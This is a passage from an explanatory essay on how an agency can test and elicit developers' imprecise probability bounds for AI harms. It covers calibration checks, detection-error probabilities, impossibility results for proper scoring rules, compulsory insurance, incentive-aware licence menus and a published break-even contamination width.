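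In simulations with two predictors and 400 test cases, the new test detected credal sets that only narrowly excluded the truth, though one of its four measures of calibration error was less reliable. On real images, the results depended heavily on which measure was used, so an agency should choose the measure before a developer submits a set.

Jürgens and colleagues point out that passing a calibration test does not prove that the set contains the true probability. If half of a system's actions never cause harm and the other half cause it 2% of the time, a set that gives every action a harm probability of exactly 1% is calibrated, but it understates the risk of the dangerous half by a factor of two.

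The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a check that can also show when a set is too wide. In it, a statistician receives data generated by either the best estimate or the worst member of the set, with equal chances, and has to guess which. The detection-error probability is the chance that the best possible guess is wrong. If it is near 50%, the statistician can hardly tell the two apart. If it is near 0, the statistician can easily tell them apart, which is a sign that the set is too wide.

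Suppose the best estimate of the probability of harm is 0.001 and the worst member of the set is 0.01, and a statistician has to guess which is correct. With 100 runs, the statistician should guess 0.01 if there is any harm, and will be wrong about 23% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the best rule is to guess 0.01 if there are at least four harms, and the error falls to about 1.5%. If the agency requires an error of at least 10% to keep 0.01 in the set, it can keep it after 100 runs but not after 1,000. Someone also has to choose the 10% threshold, which is a convention.

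### Why no score rewards an honest set

Weather forecasters can be scored in a way that rewards them for reporting the probabilities they believe. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is p minimizes their expected penalty by reporting p. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is always the only best choice.

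Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no strictly proper real-valued score exists for lower and upper probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalised the theorem slightly. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, proved a related result. If honestly reporting a credal set must score at least as well as any other report under every distribution in the set, then the score must be the same for all reports.

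The Brier score shows why. Someone who knows nothing should report the interval from 0 to 1. Their set includes a probability of 0, under which a forecast of 0 has no penalty, so the interval report must also have no penalty when the event doesn't happen. By the same argument for a probability of 1, it must have no penalty when the event happens. But then someone who is sure the probability is 0.5 would do better to claim ignorance, because they expect a penalty of 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

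Later work recovers part of what the theorem rules out. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) score single numbers instead of sets and ask which numbers a forecaster's decision rule allows. E-admissibility allows exactly the members of the set, and maximality allows its closed convex hull. Since the forecaster submits only one number for scoring, the questioner has to trust them to list the other allowed numbers.

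Gamma-maximin selects just one number, but for rare harms it is the one a verifier needs. If a forecaster reports q and the probability is p, the expected Brier penalty is

q² + p(1 − 2q)

When the reported probability q is below 1/2, the expected penalty is highest if the true probability p equals the upper probability. Reporting the upper probability minimizes that worst case, so a forecaster whose set runs from 0.001 to 0.02 reports 0.02.

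Singh and colleagues recover the whole set by randomising. The decision-maker announces the odds of using various weightings of the set's members, draws one after receiving the report, and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting gain. The forecaster has to get the whole set right because any weighting might be drawn. This assumes that forecasters weigh their own beliefs as the decision-maker announces. The decision must also be sensitive to small changes in the report, which rules out a bare choice between permission and refusal.

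None of these schemes would keep a developer honest if it stood to gain a lot from permission. Suppose it believes the upper probability is 2% but reports 1%. Its expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.0001 (0.01²) of the stake. If permission is worth 10 million, the stake would have to exceed 100 billion to deter this. Scores are therefore better suited to an assessor who gains nothing from the verdict.

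### Making the proposer sell cover

An agency could instead require the developer to sell insurance against the harm at a premium rate equal to its stated bound. A developer that charges 1% but believes the risk is 2% expects to lose 1% of the sum insured. The sum insured would have to exceed 1 billion for that expected loss to outweigh a permission worth 10 million. That is a hundredth of the stake the Brier score would need, but more than many developers could pay.

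Better-informed customers would also be a problem for open sales. Schervish and colleagues consider a bookmaker whose customer already knows whether the event will happen. The bookmaker can avoid a loss only by offering to buy at 0 and sell at 1, which is the vacuous interval. The agency can avoid this problem by being the only buyer, fixing the amount in advance and requiring the developer to deposit the money. The audit would then penalise a bound that is too low but not one that is too high.

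### Licences that work as bets

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* uses a similar bet to make developers act on what they know. A regulator can see only how a system performs on a finite sample. Each developer pays an entry fee C and picks a licence from a menu. The sample then determines the most the developer can earn under that licence, between 0 and a market cap R. The menu is meant to keep non-compliant developers out, because they expect to earn no more than the fee, while offering every compliant developer a licence it expects to be profitable.

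The main theorem is that such a menu exists exactly when the non-compliant distributions of evidence form a closed, convex credal set. This set contains the distributions the regulator forbids and does not describe the verifier's uncertainty.

Convexity is necessary because a licence's expected value under a mixture is the weighted average of its values under the components. If two systems can't recover the fee from any licence, neither can a random mixture of them, so the regulator can't make a licence profitable for that mixture even if it complies. Conversely, for any distribution outside a closed convex set, some payoff is worth more under that distribution than under any member of the set. The regulator can rescale this payoff into a licence worth at most C to every non-compliant developer and more than C to the compliant one.

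A ceiling on one harm meets the condition, because mixing two systems at or above the ceiling never produces one below it. A checklist of requirements often doesn't meet it. Suppose the rates of two harms must each be below 1.5%. One system causes the first harm in 2% of runs and never causes the second, and another does the reverse. Each system breaks one of the limits, but a developer that switches between them at random with equal probability causes each harm in 1% of runs and complies. The regulator could forbid every combination of rates that such mixing can produce, but this would also exclude a single system that causes each harm in 1% of runs without any mixing. It could instead limit a weighted sum of the rates.

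A simple licence charges a fee C and pays R if the system passes a test. It deters non-compliant developers if their chance of passing is at most C/R. In a simulation where C was 15% of R, all non-compliant developers entered once their chance of passing was above 15%. When the test was too strict, compliant developers also stayed out.

In the first of three main experiments, a developer mixed three forbidden distributions equally. It obtained a licence from a regulator that tested against each distribution separately, but not from a regulator that tested against their convex hull.

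The second used pictures of birds in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appeared on water. An ordinary network often relied on the background, which the regulator wanted to prevent, while a compliant network had been trained to do well on the group where it performed worst. The fee was 15 and the cap 250. After 300 samples for setting up the test, the compliant network's licence grew to the cap, and the ordinary network never recovered its fee. This was an easy case because the regulator had built the forbidden set from the ordinary network, mixed with random guesses.

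The third limited the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to 0.6, without writing down the forbidden set. The regulator used a statistic that overstates the gap, so the guarantee against non-compliant developers still held, but a compliant developer with a gap of 0.5 might stay out. Developers started to enter at a gap of 0.45.

The theory assumes that developers act alone and maximise expected profit, so a developer that wrongly believes its system is safe may still enter. The regulator also has to decide what to forbid. Licences can draw on a developer's private knowledge of its system, but they don't determine the verifier's credal set.

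### Harms that have never occurred

Calibration tests, such as checks on held-out data, are useless for a harm that has never occurred, because a credal set that gives it a probability of exactly 0 passes all of them. A forecaster who always says 0 likewise has a perfect Brier score until the harm first occurs.

Detection-error probabilities at least show how poorly the data distinguish one harm rate from another. With 1,000 runs, a statistician trying to tell a harm rate of one in a million from one in 10,000 will be wrong about 45% of the time. An agency that excludes the higher rate therefore needs a reason other than the results of those runs.

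Licences also become weak. Suppose a rate of one in 10,000 or more is non-compliant and the regulator sees 1,000 runs. A non-compliant system has up to a 90% chance of a clean record, so a licence that pays only for a clean record can pay at most about 1.1 times the fee before non-compliant developers could expect to profit. Even a perfectly safe developer would then expect a profit of only about a tenth of the fee, and small additional costs could keep it out.

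Compulsory cover can still deter a developer before any harm occurs if the deposit would survive the disaster and someone would be left to collect it. The agency can also test an assessor on near misses and component failures, but it must then argue that skill at predicting those carries over to catastrophes.

### Publishing the break-even width

The agency can also report how wide the set could be before the verdict changed. For a best estimate of 0.001 and a ceiling of 0.01, the contamination class permits the system as long as

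(1 − ε) × 0.001 + ε ≤ 0.01

This holds until ε reaches 0.009/0.999, or about 0.009. The report would state that permission still applies unless the chance that the model is worthless exceeds about 0.9%.

A disagreement about ε matters only when the proposed values fall on opposite sides of this figure, 0.009. If the developer wants 0.005 and the regulator wants 0.008, they don't need to agree on a value, because both permit the system. If the regulator wants 0.02, they have to settle whether ε is above or below 0.009. Nobody can hide a convenient width inside the calculation, and outsiders can compare the figure with the width they think the model warrants.

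But the figure depends on what kind of error the class allows.

| Possible error in the estimate of 0.001 | Permission survives until |
|---|---|
| Worthless with probability ε, and harm could then be certain | ε is about 0.9% |
| Worthless with probability ε, and harm is then at most 10% likely | ε is about 9% |
| Worthless with probability ε, and harm is then at most 2% likely | ε is about 47% |
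| Odds too low by a factor of k | k is about 10 |

A developer would prefer to publish the 47% figure, so the regulator should either fix the class in advance or require the developer to defend the cap on harm as a separate claim.

The break-even figure is also not evidence that the model is reliable. If two systems have a best estimate of one in a million, both break even at an ε of about 1%, even if engineers tested one for years and the other for a day. Readers could easily mistake that 1% for a measured margin of safety. An agency should publish the break-even figure but not use it in place of a chosen width. Before the agency permits the system, a named assessor still has to explain why the true ε is likely to be below the break-even value.
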